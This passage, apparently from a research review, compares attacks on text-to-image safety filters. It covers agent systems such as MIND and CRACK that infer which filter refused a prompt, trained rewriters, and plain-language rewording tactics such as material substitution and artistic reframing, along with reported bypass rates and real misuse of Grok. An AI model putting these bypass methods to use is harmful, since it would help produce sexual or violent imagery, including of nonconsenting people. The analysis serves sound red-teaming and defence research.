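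PromptTune's results support a similar conclusion. Its untrained rewriter did well against the word list and the image classifier, so ordinary rewording accounts for much of the effect. The large gain from training came against one specific text classifier, and this kind of gain seems least likely to carry over to a different filter. Testing on a second text classifier would settle this with little effort.

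### When training pays for itself

If training takes T queries and saves s queries on each later target prompt, the attacker breaks even after T / s target prompts.

For PromptTune, two versions of each of 66,000 prompts make T = 132,000. Jiang and colleagues also used its output as the starting point for SneakyPrompt's search, which gives a direct measure of s. Averaged over the three collections, the search needed 4.4 fewer queries against the text classifier and 5.8 fewer against the image classifier. The attacker would break even after about

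132,000 / 4.4 = 30,000 target prompts

in the first case and 23,000 in the second. The better starting point also raised the success rate against the text classifier from 62% to 97%, which the sum ignores.

A much smaller training set may be enough. In a separate test on violent content by Jiang and colleagues, training on only 3,000 target prompts raised the bypass rate against the text classifier from 59% to 73%. If training took 6,000 queries and still saved 4.4 queries per target prompt, it would break even after about 1,400 target prompts.

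Reason2Attack's reinforcement learning used eight versions of each of 2,490 prompts, or 19,920 queries if training went through them once. The 400 reasoning examples required at least one query each, so the training total, T, is at least 20,320. SneakyPrompt uses 20.6 queries per prompt, and the trained rewriter uses about 18 fewer, so it takes roughly 1,100 target prompts to make up for the training queries.

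Comparing against SneakyPrompt favors training, though, because an attacker who has a language model can use it untrained. The untrained Llama model averaged 4.5 queries and succeeded 49% of the time, or 9.2 queries per success, while the trained one needed 2.8. That saving of 6.4 queries per success offsets the queries used in training after about 3,200 successes. Few people want that many forbidden images, but a company testing its own filters, or someone selling access to a rewriter, might well reach that number.

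All of this assumes that the attacker trains against the hosted generator. Sending it tens of thousands of requests, many of them refused, could well get the attacker's account closed. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their commercial tests by reusing prompts written for an open model. An attacker who does the same sends no training queries to the service and pays only for computing time. If each of the 20,320 pictures took five seconds, generating them would take one graphics card about 28 hours. Measured in online queries, the training would then be worthwhile from the first target prompt on which the trained rewriter does better than an untrained one. None of these papers reports that comparison for DALL·E 3 or Midjourney.

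## CRACK and defence profiling: agents that infer which safeguard stopped them

SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer learn only that a filter blocked a prompt, not which filter or why. A service with several safeguards can refuse a request in different ways, and the difference may show what the attacker needs to change. Two systems from 2026 try to use this. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, which profiles a service's safeguards from its responses. (Dongdong Yang, the lead author, is not the Yang of SneakyPrompt.) *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CRACK, which gets its diagnosis from imitation filters that the attacker runs.

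### Three ways to be turned down

Suppose again that the target prompt is "a cat asleep on a windowsill" and the service forbids cats and dogs. The user might see any of three outcomes.

When the service returns a written refusal and no picture, Dongdong Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a text filter stopped the prompt before the generator drew anything. A word list containing "cat" would block a prompt this way, and the attacker's next step would be to change the wording.

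The service may return a black or blurred picture. This means the prompt got past the text filter and the generator drew the cat, but a filter that checks finished pictures detected it. Describing the cat without naming it won't help, because the picture will still show a cat.

The generator may instead return a normal picture of a windowsill with a cushion where the cat should be. No filter has refused the request. Perhaps the provider rewrote the prompt to leave out the cat, or the image model's developers trained it not to draw cats. The attacker then has to find a description that still leads the model to draw one.

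These readings are assumptions and will sometimes be wrong. When DALL·E 3's image classifier flagged a racy picture, the system drew a tamer one, so a sanitised picture from that service could point to an image filter. A service can also send a written refusal after its image filter has blocked the picture, or use the same message for every refusal. Sometimes the generator simply draws badly, and a cat that looks like a cushion has nothing to do with a safeguard.

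Not every recent attack attempts this kind of diagnosis. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores how harmful each prompt and its picture are, and steers its rewriter towards words that have produced harmful pictures from harmless-looking prompts.

### What MIND's profile contains

MIND works on five prompts at a time. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classifies each response using CLIP and NudeNet, a nudity detector. The possible classes are the three outcomes above, success, and a near miss, where the forbidden content appears in the wrong scene.

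The profile has four parts:

- a number from 0 to 1 for how much the service relies on checking images rather than text
- a number from 0 to 1 for how strict it is overall
- a number from 0 to 1 for the risk that rewording will lose the meaning of the target prompt
- a list of concepts, each with an estimated probability that the service will block it.

After a written refusal or a sanitised picture, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, names the concept most likely to have caused it. If G is the current estimate for that concept and p is the model's confidence in its explanation, the program replaces G with

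G + 0.3 · (1 − G) · p.

If the estimate for "cat" starts at 0.2 and DeepSeek attributes the refusal to the cat with 90% confidence, the estimate rises to 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.42. A second refusal with the same explanation raises it to about 0.57.

When a picture is blocked, MIND instead raises the number for image checking and, as described, doesn't update the list of concepts. If a classifier blacks out cats, the profile would record that the service checks pictures, but not that cats trigger the block.

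Dongdong Yang and colleagues call the update approximately Bayesian. A Bayesian estimate would also fall when the evidence pointed the other way, for example when several prompts mentioning a windowsill passed. The formula above can only raise an estimate, so if DeepSeek once attributes a failed prompt to the windowsill, the estimate for the windowsill never comes back down.

The researchers tested how much such mistakes matter by adding noise to DeepSeek's explanations. With 20% noise, the number of prompts that got past a text classifier fell from 84 out of 95 to 80. Either the profile tolerates errors well, or the explanations don't contribute very much.

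### From profile to prompt

DeepSeek turns the profile into written advice, such as making the scene more abstract if the service seems to check pictures closely. The rewriter is a much smaller model, either Vicuna-7B or an 8-billion-parameter Llama that no longer refuses such tasks. It receives the advice along with prompts and strategies that worked against similar profiles. MIND keeps the two best prompts from each round and runs for up to ten rounds, or roughly 50 online queries at most.

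To choose the best prompts, it gives each one a reward. In the windowsill example, with a cat detector in place of NudeNet, the rewards might be:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Written refusal | 0 |
| Blocked picture | 0.01 |
| A cushion on the windowsill, CLIP similarity 0.24 | 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 |
| A cat in the wrong scene, similarity 0.20, detector score 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 − (0.26 − 0.20) = 0.89 |
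| A cat on the windowsill, similarity 0.28, detector score 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.28 ≈ 1.25 |

The reward is nearly the same for a refusal as for a blocked picture, although a prompt that produces a blocked picture has already passed the text filter. The rewriter gets this information almost entirely from the profile. The reward is also much higher for a picture of a cat in the wrong place than for one of the right place with no cat, so the search should tend to find forbidden pictures first and ones faithful to the original prompt later.

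### MIND on commercial services

Dongdong Yang and colleagues tested three commercial services: Alibaba's Wan-2.5, ByteDance's Seedream-5.0 and Google's Gemini-3-pro. They don't say when they ran the tests. They used 95 prompts for sexual content from I2P, a public collection of prompts written by real users. They counted an attack as successful if NudeNet flagged the picture. A stricter count also required a CLIP similarity of at least 0.26.

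They compared MIND with six older attacks, including SneakyPrompt, DACA and JailFuzzer. MMA-Diffusion, which optimises its prompts using gradients from an open model, was the strongest of the six on all three services. The table gives the results with Llama as the rewriter.

| Service | MMA-Diffusion | MIND | MIND, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.5 | 30.53% | 91.58% | 81.05% |
| Seedream-5.0 | 32.63% | 86.32% | 72.63% |
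| Gemini-3-pro | 22.11% | 70.52% | 57.89% |

With Vicuna as the rewriter, MIND's rates were 9 to 14 percentage points lower on the looser count. Wan-2.5 was also the only commercial service in a test with 100 prompts about violence. There, MIND with Llama reached 97%, while MMA-Diffusion reached 69%.

MIND achieved a rate of at most 24.21% against a stack of defences that the researchers built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, far below its rate on any of the commercial services. The stack combined the built-in filter, a text classifier and Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers image generation away from unsafe content.

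These tests use NudeNet both to compute part of the reward and to decide whether the attack succeeded, so the search can find pictures that merely fool NudeNet. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) compared NudeNet's labels with human labels on pictures from several hosted generators. Human annotators judged only 17% of the pictures that NudeNet flagged from Google's Nano Banana 2 to be explicit, compared with 67% for DALL·E 3. NudeNet also missed most of the explicit pictures, so its errors can lower a measured success rate as well as raise it.

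Kharlapenko and colleagues did not test MIND. In its developers' own check, two people looked at 100 of MIND's results and reportedly agreed well with the NudeNet detector. The MIND paper gives a figure for how well they agreed with each other, but none for their agreement with NudeNet.

### Profiling or better helpers

Dongdong Yang and colleagues removed parts of MIND one at a time and reran the 95 sexual-content prompts on Stable Diffusion XL to find out which parts matter.

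| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full MIND | 97.89% | 14.33 |
| Without memory of earlier successes | 91.58% | 15.40 |
| With only yes-or-no feedback | 84.21% | 23.40 |
| Without the profile | 83.16% | 24.96 |

CRACK had 14 more successes with the profile than without it and used over ten fewer queries per prompt, but some of that benefit may come from a strong model advising a weak one. Removing the profile also removes DeepSeek's analysis and advice, and the yes-or-no version loses the detailed feedback of a model with 235 billion parameters. The experiment doesn't include a version in which DeepSeek analyses the same failures and gives advice without keeping a profile.

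Stable Diffusion XL is also a strange choice for this experiment, because it is an open model and the paper doesn't mention any filter attached to it. If there was none, MIND had no refusals or blocked pictures to interpret, only pictures that were tamer than the target. The experiment would then show little about whether MIND can tell one safeguard from another.

MMA-Diffusion reached 63.16% on this model, and MIND did 20 percentage points better even without its profile. The profile therefore accounts for less than half of MIND's lead over MMA-Diffusion. The paper states that all the attacks had comparable query settings, but it does not state that the older ones had comparable language models. JailFuzzer's original agents had about 13 billion parameters each.

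In a separate experiment testing the diagnosis itself, MIND correctly identified the type of defence after one round in 82% to 98% of cases, depending on which of six defences the researchers had installed. This is the best evidence that a system's responses reveal something about its safeguards. However, the researchers set up these filters themselves, and a text filter presumably produced a clear refusal and an image filter a blank picture. Nobody outside the companies can check the same diagnosis on Wan-2.5 or Gemini.

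### CRACK's three agents

CRACK assumes the attacker sees only whether a request passed and, if it did, the resulting image. Because refusals don't show which filter blocked the request, CRACK uses stand-ins for the service's filters. All three of its agents run on the language model DeepSeek V3.

The Attack Agent rewrites the prompt using one of five general strategies. A small neural network chooses the strategy and learns from the results, much as SneakyPrompt's network learns to choose words.

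The Defence Agent runs the new prompt through three imitation filters: a word list, a language model that rates the prompt's risk, and a CLIP check that compares the picture with forbidden concepts. It reports each result separately. The Judge Agent then compares the new prompt with the previous one and scores whether it has become less likely to be blocked while keeping its meaning. The process runs for three rounds.

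For the windowsill prompt, the Attack Agent might first describe the cat instead of naming it. The Defence Agent reports that the prompt passed the word list and the language model, but that the picture is too close to "cat". In the next round, the Attack Agent can keep the wording and change the composition.

CRACK's process is closer to an editor's review than to a debate, which is what Wen and colleagues call it. Its agents have fixed jobs and never argue back, whereas in most research on debate between language models, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own.

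The accuracy of the diagnosis depends on how closely the three stand-ins match the real filters. Wen and colleagues expect a prompt that passes all three to pass the real filters with high probability, because most filters check for the same kinds of evidence. They don't measure how often this happens on a commercial service.

The Judge Agent's score also has a weakness. It is 0.3 times the language model's rating, which runs from −10 to 10, plus 0.7 times a CLIP term that rises as the new prompt moves away from the forbidden concept. The CLIP term therefore rewards the cushion over the cat, and only the language model's rating counters this. The CLIP term is probably too small to do much harm, because a change of 0.05 in similarity changes the score by 0.7 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.35, while a rating of 5 adds 1.5. The strategy network also gains 10 points for a prompt that passes and loses 10 for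 one that doesn't, which outweighs both.

### Why mixed filters should call for a diagnosis

The case for separate agents rests on the idea that filters of different kinds pull a prompt in different directions. Give each filter m a score f_m(x) for a prompt x, and let it refuse whenever the score is zero or more. The gradient ∇f_m is the direction in which that score rises fastest. If two filters satisfy

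∇f_m(x) · ∇f_n(x) < 0,

a small step that lowers the first filter's score as fast as possible raises the second's. A more vivid description of the ears and whiskers, for instance, may take the prompt further from a word list while making the cat in the picture easier to recognise. An attacker who learns only that the service refused can't tell which of the two filters to work on.

To test whether getting past one filter makes another harder to pass, Wen and colleagues used each rewriting strategy alone on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Metaphors succeeded about 65% of the time against an image classifier but 53% against a filter that considers text and picture together. Spreading the content over a chain of reasoning steps succeeded 71% of the time against the word list and 56% against the image classifier. Choosing among the strategies raised success to at least 74% on every filter. These results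 show that the filters have different weaknesses, which is already a good reason to diagnose them, but they don't establish that getting past one makes another harder to pass.

Combining filters reduced the share of rewritten prompts that succeeded. In the paper's test, DeepSeek V3 wrote 10,000 random paraphrases of forbidden prompts. With text filtering alone, 12.3% passed and still produced a matching picture. Adding an image filter reduced this to 2.7%, and adding a filter that compares text and image reduced it to 0.4%. The paper doesn't give the pass rate for each filter on its own, so we can't tell whether the combination blocked more than it would have if the filters worked independently.

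They also argue that the prompts that work lie in scattered pockets, which would trap a search that keeps moving in one direction. To test this, they took pairs of successful prompts and tried the prompt nearest to each pair's midpoint in CLIP's embedding space. Only 16% to 24% of these midpoint prompts worked. However, they don't say whether the two prompts in each pair shared a target. If the prompts described different scenes, a failure at the midpoint would be unsurprising.

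### CRACK's results

For I2P and UnsafeDiff (which covers violence, gore and discrimination), an attack succeeded if the prompt passed every filter and the image classifier Q16 labelled the picture unsafe. NudeNet replaced Q16 for 200 explicit prompts. The picture did not have to reach a minimum CLIP similarity.

Wen and colleagues also tested Midjourney, but DALL·E 3 is the only commercial service with figures in the main text. CRACK succeeded on DALL·E 3 for 43.57% of the I2P prompts, 49.02% of the UnsafeDiff prompts and 39.01% of the explicit ones. The best of six older attacks reached about 25% or 26% on each set. When the researchers reused successful prompts, only 22% to 25% worked again. The main text doesn't give the dates of the tests or the number of prompts from I2P and UnsafeDiff. The tests presumably took place before OpenAI's planned shutdown of DALL·E 3 in May 2026, which was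 four months before the paper appeared.

The abstract gives a success rate of up to 99.63% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is a re-use rate. The highest one-time rate was 99.30%, against the word list combined with the model's built-in filter. Each Stable Diffusion test combined the built-in filter with only one other, so the tests cover fewer layers than the theory is meant to address.

Wen and colleagues also report that CRACK needs only six queries, compared with about 30 for JailFuzzer and 40 for SneakyPrompt. They get six by counting one evaluation by the Defence Agent and one score from the Judge Agent in each of three rounds. Those are calls to the attacker's own agents, so the number of pictures requested from the service could be lower or higher than six. The comparison with the other attacks means little until someone counts those pictures.

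### Debate or simply more attempts

The researchers removed parts of CRACK as well. The table gives one-time success rates for the I2P prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Version | Text-and-image filter | Word list | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CRACK | 83.01% | 99.30% | 95.16% |
| Without the Judge Agent | 61.13% | 78.06% | 72.13% |
| Attack Agent alone | 60.12% | 83.10% | 55.12% |
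| Without learning which strategy to use | 54.65% | 69.16% | 70.01% |
| Without the Defence Agent | 44.15% | 70.03% | 61.33% |
| One strategy only | 43.12% | 62.13% | 56.45% |

The full system did much better than every reduced version. But the Attack Agent alone, with no feedback, beat the version without a Defence Agent on two of the three filters. Giving the attacker a judge but no diagnosis seems to have made it worse, which fits the claim that the diagnosis matters. It is harder to explain why the Attack Agent alone also beat the version that kept all three agents but stopped learning, again on two filters. Perhaps the versions didn't have the same number of attempts.

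That number matters a great deal, because an attack needs only one success. Suppose that the Attack Agent's 60.12% is its success rate for a single attempt and that attempts are independent. Two attempts would then succeed for

1 − (1 − 0.6012)² ≈ 84%

of prompts, slightly more than the full system. Three would match it against the word list, and four against the image classifier. Real attempts at the same difficult prompt aren't independent, so the attacker would need more than this. Still, the natural comparison for a three-round system is a lone attacker that gets to try several times, and the paper doesn't include one.

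Research on other tasks gives some reason to doubt the value of debate. *Debate or Vote* (2025) reports that a majority vote among several language models accounts for most of the improvement usually credited to debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models debating for three rounds did better than one model answering once, but no better than a majority vote over nine independent answers from one model. Those experiments used questions with correct answers, such as school mathematics, and none of the models had a specialised job. CRACK's Defence Agent adds information that the attacker wouldn't otherwise have, so it could help where an ordinary debate does not.

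The choice of language model is another possible explanation, since DeepSeek V3 is far larger than the models that JailFuzzer's developers used. Wen and colleagues report that replacing DeepSeek V3 with other models made little difference, which would count against this explanation if some of the replacements were small. They don't report running the older attacks with DeepSeek V3.

### When the target is an agent

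*OrchJail*, posted in May 2026, makes a fairer comparison on this point, since Jianming Chen and colleagues gave the same 13-billion-parameter model to their own attack, DACA and JailFuzzer. Its targets are three research agents, GenArtist, CREA and LayerCraft, which build a picture by calling a series of tools. The attacker can see each tool call and the text sent with it. After a success, OrchJail works out which phrases in the prompt probably led to which steps, and it favours new prompts that should produce a similar plan. With the cat filter, the agent might draw an empty windowsill, add a small furry shape and then edit its ears and tail, without any single step asking for a cat. The rewriter therefore tries to influence how the work is divided and ordered as well as the wording, and it relies less on refusals than on records of successful plans. On 100 prompts from Deng and Chen's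 work, OrchJail succeeded 66% to 92% of the time, depending on the agent, about ten percentage points more than JailFuzzer in each case. It averaged 7 to 14 queries, between one and two fewer than JailFuzzer. Removing the analysis of tool calls lowered the success rate more than any other removal the researchers tested, so the gain doesn't come only from the shared language model. However, the success criterion as printed compares the picture with the reworded prompt instead of the target prompt, so a request for "something soft" that produced a cushion could count as a success. The attack also depends on seeing the tool calls, which a hosted service doesn't have to reveal.

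## Hand-written workarounds compared with automated rewriting

MIND, CRACK and OrchJail need someone to install and connect several models. A person can also simply reword a refused request by hand. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on current services, using only ordinary sentences and no search or training.

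### Five kinds of plain-language rewording

Suppose again that a service forbids cats and dogs. In artistic reframing, the prompt describes the cat as part of a famous painting. In lifestyle camouflage, it hides the cat in a long description of a fashionable living room. Pseudo-educational framing presents the image as a veterinary poster, and material substitution describes a cat made of some harmless material. Ambiguous action substitution, which is for violent scenes, gives an innocent explanation for something that looks threatening. For example, the prompt might say that a dog with its jaws around a kitten is carrying it to safety.

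Most hand-written workarounds mention the forbidden content more or less openly and give the service a reason to draw it, whereas DACA's prompts leave it out, so that it appears only in the resulting picture.

Mustafa and colleagues made 150 attempts with each kind of rewording. The table gives the share that succeeded on each of four services.

| Rewording | Gemini | Grok | Qwen | Sora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
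| Material substitution | 71.33% | 73.67% | 69.33% | 74.00% |
| Artistic reframing | 62.00% | 69.33% | 59.67% | 66.67% |
| Ambiguous action | 59.33% | 63.00% | 58.67% | 62.33% |
| Pseudo-educational framing | 50.00% | 56.67% | 52.00% | 54.67% |
| Lifestyle camouflage | 50.67% | 54.00% | 51.33% | 49.33% |

The kind of rewording mattered more than the service. Material substitution averaged 72% and lifestyle camouflage 51%, while the service averages ranged only from 58% for Qwen to 63% for Grok. With 150 attempts, each rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which is too large to rank the services.

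Four of the twenty rates don't correspond to a whole number of successes. Sora's 62.33%, for instance, would be 93.5 out of 150. Perhaps the researchers averaged two people's verdicts on each picture, but they don't mention this. They also name products without giving the image model behind each one or the dates of the tests.

### What counted as a success

An attack succeeded if at least one of a set number of pictures got past the safeguards and showed restricted content. For the hosted services, Mustafa and colleagues don't give that number, and they say only that they judged the pictures using a combination of existing safety checkers and their own inspection.

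They also don't report how often the services accepted the same requests without any rewording. Midjourney produced harmful pictures for 72% of Reason2Attack's violent prompts as originally written, so without that baseline, a rate of 60% after rewording could mean that the rewording had a large effect or almost none.

Material substitution changes what the picture shows. A porcelain cat is a figurine rather than an animal, and a provider that forbids nude photographs may allow pictures of nude statues. Some of the 72% may therefore be pictures that the provider never meant to block.

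The prompts also came from researchers who study these attacks. No untrained users took part, and nobody timed the work. The experiment shows that plain language can be enough to get past the safeguards, but people with less practice may do worse.

### The same prompts against automated attacks

The highest success rate in the abstract, 74.47%, comes from a separate test on Stable Diffusion, an open model. In that test, Mustafa and colleagues started from the I2P collection and compared their prompts with published automated attacks. They checked the images with Stable Diffusion's own checker, Q16, and a third classifier of unsafe images. The 74.47% is for material substitution, measured with Q16 and four pictures per prompt.

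The table gives averages over the three checkers. PLA, like MMA-Diffusion, is an automated attack that optimises its prompts. For the hand-written prompts, the averages printed in the paper don't match the individual rates, so the table uses averages recalculated from those rates. The paper's figure for lifestyle camouflage with four pictures was ten points too low.

| Attack | One picture | Four pictures |
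|---|---|---|
| Material substitution | 52.6% | 71.6% |
| Artistic reframing | 29.8% | 53.6% |
| Ambiguous action | 27.3% | 53.0% |
| Pseudo-educational framing | 26.4% | 52.0% |
| Lifestyle camouflage | 16.4% | 45.5% |
| SneakyPrompt | 20.2% | 37.9% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 58.4% | 77.8% |
| PLA | 65.8% | 86.6% |

On this model, with four pictures, every kind of hand-written prompt beat SneakyPrompt. MMA-Diffusion and PLA did better than all the hand-written prompts, though material substitution came fairly close to MMA-Diffusion.

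These numbers are hard to interpret because the researchers don't make clear whether a picture had to get past each checker or whether the checker had to flag it as harmful, which are opposite results.

Generating four pictures from a material-substitution prompt instead of one raised the chance of at least one success from 52.6% to 71.6%. If each picture had succeeded or failed independently, the chance would have risen to 95%, so some prompts must work nearly always and others hardly ever.

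### The hand-written prompts in SneakyPrompt's tests

In the first comparison of this kind, in 2023, prompts from an automated program called SneakyPrompt got past filters more often than hand-written ones. Yang and colleagues took two existing sets of hand-written prompts, one from Javier Rando and colleagues and one from Yiting Qu and colleagues, and submitted each prompt five times to Stable Diffusion with its built-in filter. Rando's prompts passed 33.30% of the time and Qu's 41.17%, compared with 69.35% for SneakyPrompt's prompts when re-used. On DALL·E 2, none of the hand-written prompts passed, while more than half of SneakyPrompt's did.

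SneakyPrompt's comparison with hand-written prompts was a weak test of what people can do. Its 69.35% rate includes only prompts that had already passed the filter once, and Yang and colleagues didn't screen the hand-written prompts this way. The filter also let through 37% of their own target prompts in the original wording. The hand-written prompts' rates of 33% and 41% are about what one would expect from people who hadn't reworded anything, although the sets described different scenes.

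Rando and colleagues had at least written their prompts for Stable Diffusion's filter. Neither set of hand-written prompts was written for DALL·E 2's filter, and none were revised after a refusal. SneakyPrompt, by contrast, could use up to 60 queries to adapt each prompt to that filter.

A person writing prompts by hand would also adapt them. Yang and colleagues left hand-written prompts out of their one-time tests because trying wordings by hand for every target prompt would take too much work. That reason is fair, but it doesn't show how often a patient person would succeed. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Mustafa and colleagues tested this by giving people the same target prompts and the same 60 queries.

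### SurrogatePrompt, where people find the pattern

For *SurrogatePrompt*, Zhongjie Ba and colleagues at Zhejiang University studied Midjourney 5.0 by hand until they understood roughly what its filter blocked. They then used software to produce many prompts that followed the same pattern.

With the cat filter, a person might notice that the service blocks the word "cat" but accepts the names of things that look like one. They can then ask ChatGPT for household objects that resemble a sleeping cat and put each one in the same sentence in place of "cat". The question sounds innocent, and the person doesn't need to mention the filter or why they are asking.

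A second source of substitutes was Midjourney's own captioning tool, which describes an uploaded picture in words. Ba and colleagues believed the filter was more lenient towards this tool's text.

The test used 276 reworded prompts that put four politicians into scenes with weapons or blood. Direct descriptions of the same scenes had all led to a ban. The table shows how many of the reworded prompts passed.

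| Source of the substitutes | Weapons | Blood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 24 of 24 | 12 of 12 | 36 of 36 |
| ChatGPT | 76 of 80 | 35 of 40 | 111 of 120 |
| Midjourney's captioning tool | 60 of 80 | 3 of 40 | 63 of 120 |

The hand-written substitutes did best, but the 36 prompts reused only three descriptions across the politicians and scenes. That is too little variety to show that people are better than ChatGPT, which succeeded 92.5% of the time. ChatGPT did provide ten descriptions instead of three, with little loss. The captioning tool's poor results don't fit the idea that Midjourney trusted its own captions. (The paper's headline bypass rate for weapons is 88%, but these counts give 87%.)

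Some of the success came from adjustments that Ba and colleagues made by trial and error to the rest of each sentence before any substitution. With those adjustments alone, Midjourney banned only 5 of 12 test prompts, gave a warning for 6 and allowed one outright. Users could appeal against a warning and get a more careful check, so Midjourney gave people graded feedback that most automated attacks never receive.

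Two of the researchers checked samples of the pictures that passed the filter. They judged only about half of the weapon scenes, and about three in ten of the bloody ones, to be harmful and to show the politician recognisably.

### Fixed tricks and feedback on newer generators

A prompt template copied from a forum can't adapt to a generator's response. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) included a fixed template of this kind in a test of seven recent generators, including two from Google and two of OpenAI's GPT Image models. The harmful content was text inside the image, such as a fraudulent notice, rather than the scene itself.

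On a set of 100 harmful instructions, direct requests succeeded 24% of the time on average. The template raised this to 27%, DACA to 28% and SneakyPrompt to 26%. ETCH, the researchers' own automated system, reached 69%. DACA and SneakyPrompt scored about the same as the template, probably because their developers built them to produce scenes rather than legible text.

In ETCH, a language model writes the prompt in three stages, and a vision-language model examines each picture and suggests changes. Without that feedback, ETCH succeeded 52% of the time on Google's Nano Banana Pro and 59% on Qwen-Image. Two rounds of feedback raised these rates to 68% and 71%, and further rounds added little.

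Most of ETCH's advantage therefore came from writing each prompt for the task, before any trial and error. A person who understood the task might do that too, but Ying and colleagues compared ETCH with a template, not with people who wrote a new prompt for each instruction.

### Skill and labour

Plain rewording takes no technical skill. Ba and colleagues worked on an ordinary laptop with a $30-a-month Midjourney subscription. Running a program such as SneakyPrompt takes some technical knowledge, although its code is public.

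The gap between hand-written workarounds and automated rewriting is getting smaller, because anyone can ask a chatbot for alternative wordings. Mustafa and colleagues point out that a small language model or a set of rules could generate their five kinds of prompt in large numbers, though they didn't test this.

A program saves more labour when somebody wants many different scenes. Suppose that writing and submitting a request by hand takes two minutes and that 60% of requests work. One picture then takes a little over three minutes, less time than installing a program would take, but a hundred different scenes take about five and a half hours. Based on Deng and Chen's figures, DACA could write enough prompts to get a hundred past DALL·E 3's filter for about $4.70, though someone would still have to look through the pictures.

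Automated rewriting has hardly any advantage over writing a prompt by hand when the goal is many pictures of one scene, because a single working prompt can be reused. Once Ba and colleagues had a working prompt, they used it to make 400 pictures with Midjourney.

### Persistence

A program can keep trying prompts after a person would get bored, until it runs out of queries. In July 2026 the security company Mindgard showed reporters a prompt that made Grok produce sexual and violent images. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Grok repeatedly refused the same prompt when the reporters tried it. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually work.

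Both accounts could be true. If a prompt works one time in ten, someone who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing only refusals. A program that makes 60 attempts would almost certainly get a picture, assuming the attempts are independent and the provider doesn't close the account first.

However, a person can learn more from each attempt. Someone who sees a cushion instead of the cat knows at once what went wrong, while SneakyPrompt receives only a slightly lower score. Newer systems use vision-language models to narrow this gap.

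### How workarounds spread

A working prompt is only a few lines of text, so it can reach thousands of people who couldn't have written it. It may not work for all of them, as the reporters found with Grok, and it may fail completely on another service. When Ba and colleagues gave Midjourney 30 explicit prompts from a public forum, it rejected all of them. Midjourney also flagged most of SneakyPrompt's published prompts, and the few that passed didn't produce explicit pictures.

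Midjourney was less strict about violence. It rejected only 12 of 60 violent prompts collected from another site and allowed another 26 after a warning. Most of these prompts probably needed no workaround.

Automated methods also use workarounds that people have found. Yang and colleagues followed a Reddit post to get GPT-3.5 to write their explicit target prompts. *ART* (2024) describes an automated tester with a language model trained on 8,183 prompts. Only five of these used a certain harmless substance to imitate something forbidden, but the model learned the trick from them. A program trained on prompts from the internet could therefore pick up a workaround that only a few people had used.

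The provider can read the forums where users share hand-written workarounds and add the exact wording of a shared prompt to its filter. This makes a shared prompt easier to block than one that a program has just made for a single user.

### After a filter changes

Ba and colleagues reported their findings to Midjourney in August 2023. Their political prompts still worked on version 5.2. Their nudity prompts worked less often and produced more cartoon-like pictures, but adding a short phrase by hand improved the results. They write that Midjourney had greatly reduced the risk from the paper's prompts by version 6. They give no success rates for either version.

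A change to a filter is thus more likely to defeat the exact wording of a prompt than the idea behind it. People can adapt an idea to a new filter with a small change, as happened with version 5.2. SneakyPrompt can also adapt, and it loses nothing when a filter changes because it starts every search from scratch. A program with a memory or a trained rewriter may have to discard some of what it learned. None of these researchers has followed the same people and programs through a series of updates, so it is hard to say which recover faster.

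The stricter limits that providers announce don't always work. In early 2026, after X announced new restrictions on Grok, nine Reuters reporters ran dozens of prompts and still got sexualised images of people who hadn't consented, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). The results are evidence of weak safeguards more than of clever wording.

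### What people who misuse hosted generators do

Reports of actual misuse mostly describe people who type their own requests or copy each other's. Mwende's *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (2025) describes a WIRED investigation of a since-deleted Reddit thread where users exchanged ways to make Gemini undress women in photographs. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes the journalist Emanuel Maiberg as saying he has watched a Telegram group trade similar workarounds for a couple of years. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports that researchers at Open Measures, which tracks online threats, found people sharing jailbreaks for AI systems in general on 4chan, Discord and Telegram.

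The largest documented case may have needed very little rewording of prompts. Over 24 hours in early January 2026, Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X, according to a researcher's count reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Users asked it to alter pictures that people had posted of themselves. At that rate, Grok produced more of these images in three hours than the 14,400 images Ba and colleagues made in their main experiment on politicians.

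None of these reports mentions an automated rewriter, and there seems to be no documented case of somebody using one to misuse a hosted generator. It may still have happened unnoticed, because journalists and researchers find misuse by reading groups where people swap tips, and someone who ran a program at home would have no reason to post there. The picture wouldn't show how its prompt was written either. The provider could notice more easily, since its logs would contain dozens of similar requests from one account within a few minutes.

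## Why published success rates and query counts differ

Published success rates for these attacks range from about 1% to 100%. Some attacks are better than others, but much of the spread comes from how researchers chose their prompts, how many tries they allowed and what they counted as a success.

The table gives one or two results for each system, as its developers reported them. The years show when the developers first posted the work, because several papers don't date their tests.

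| System | Target | Target prompts | What counted as a success | Query budget | Mean queries | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt (2023) | Stable Diffusion, built-in filter | 200 | Passed | 60 | 9.51 | 100% |
| SneakyPrompt (2023) | DALL·E 2 | 200 | Passed | 60 | 24.49 | 57.15% |
| DACA (2023) | DALL·E 3 | 100, six rewordings each | Passed | 1 | 1 | 74.8% |
| DACA (2023) | Midjourney V6 | 25 rewordings | Passed | 1 | 1 | 64.0% |
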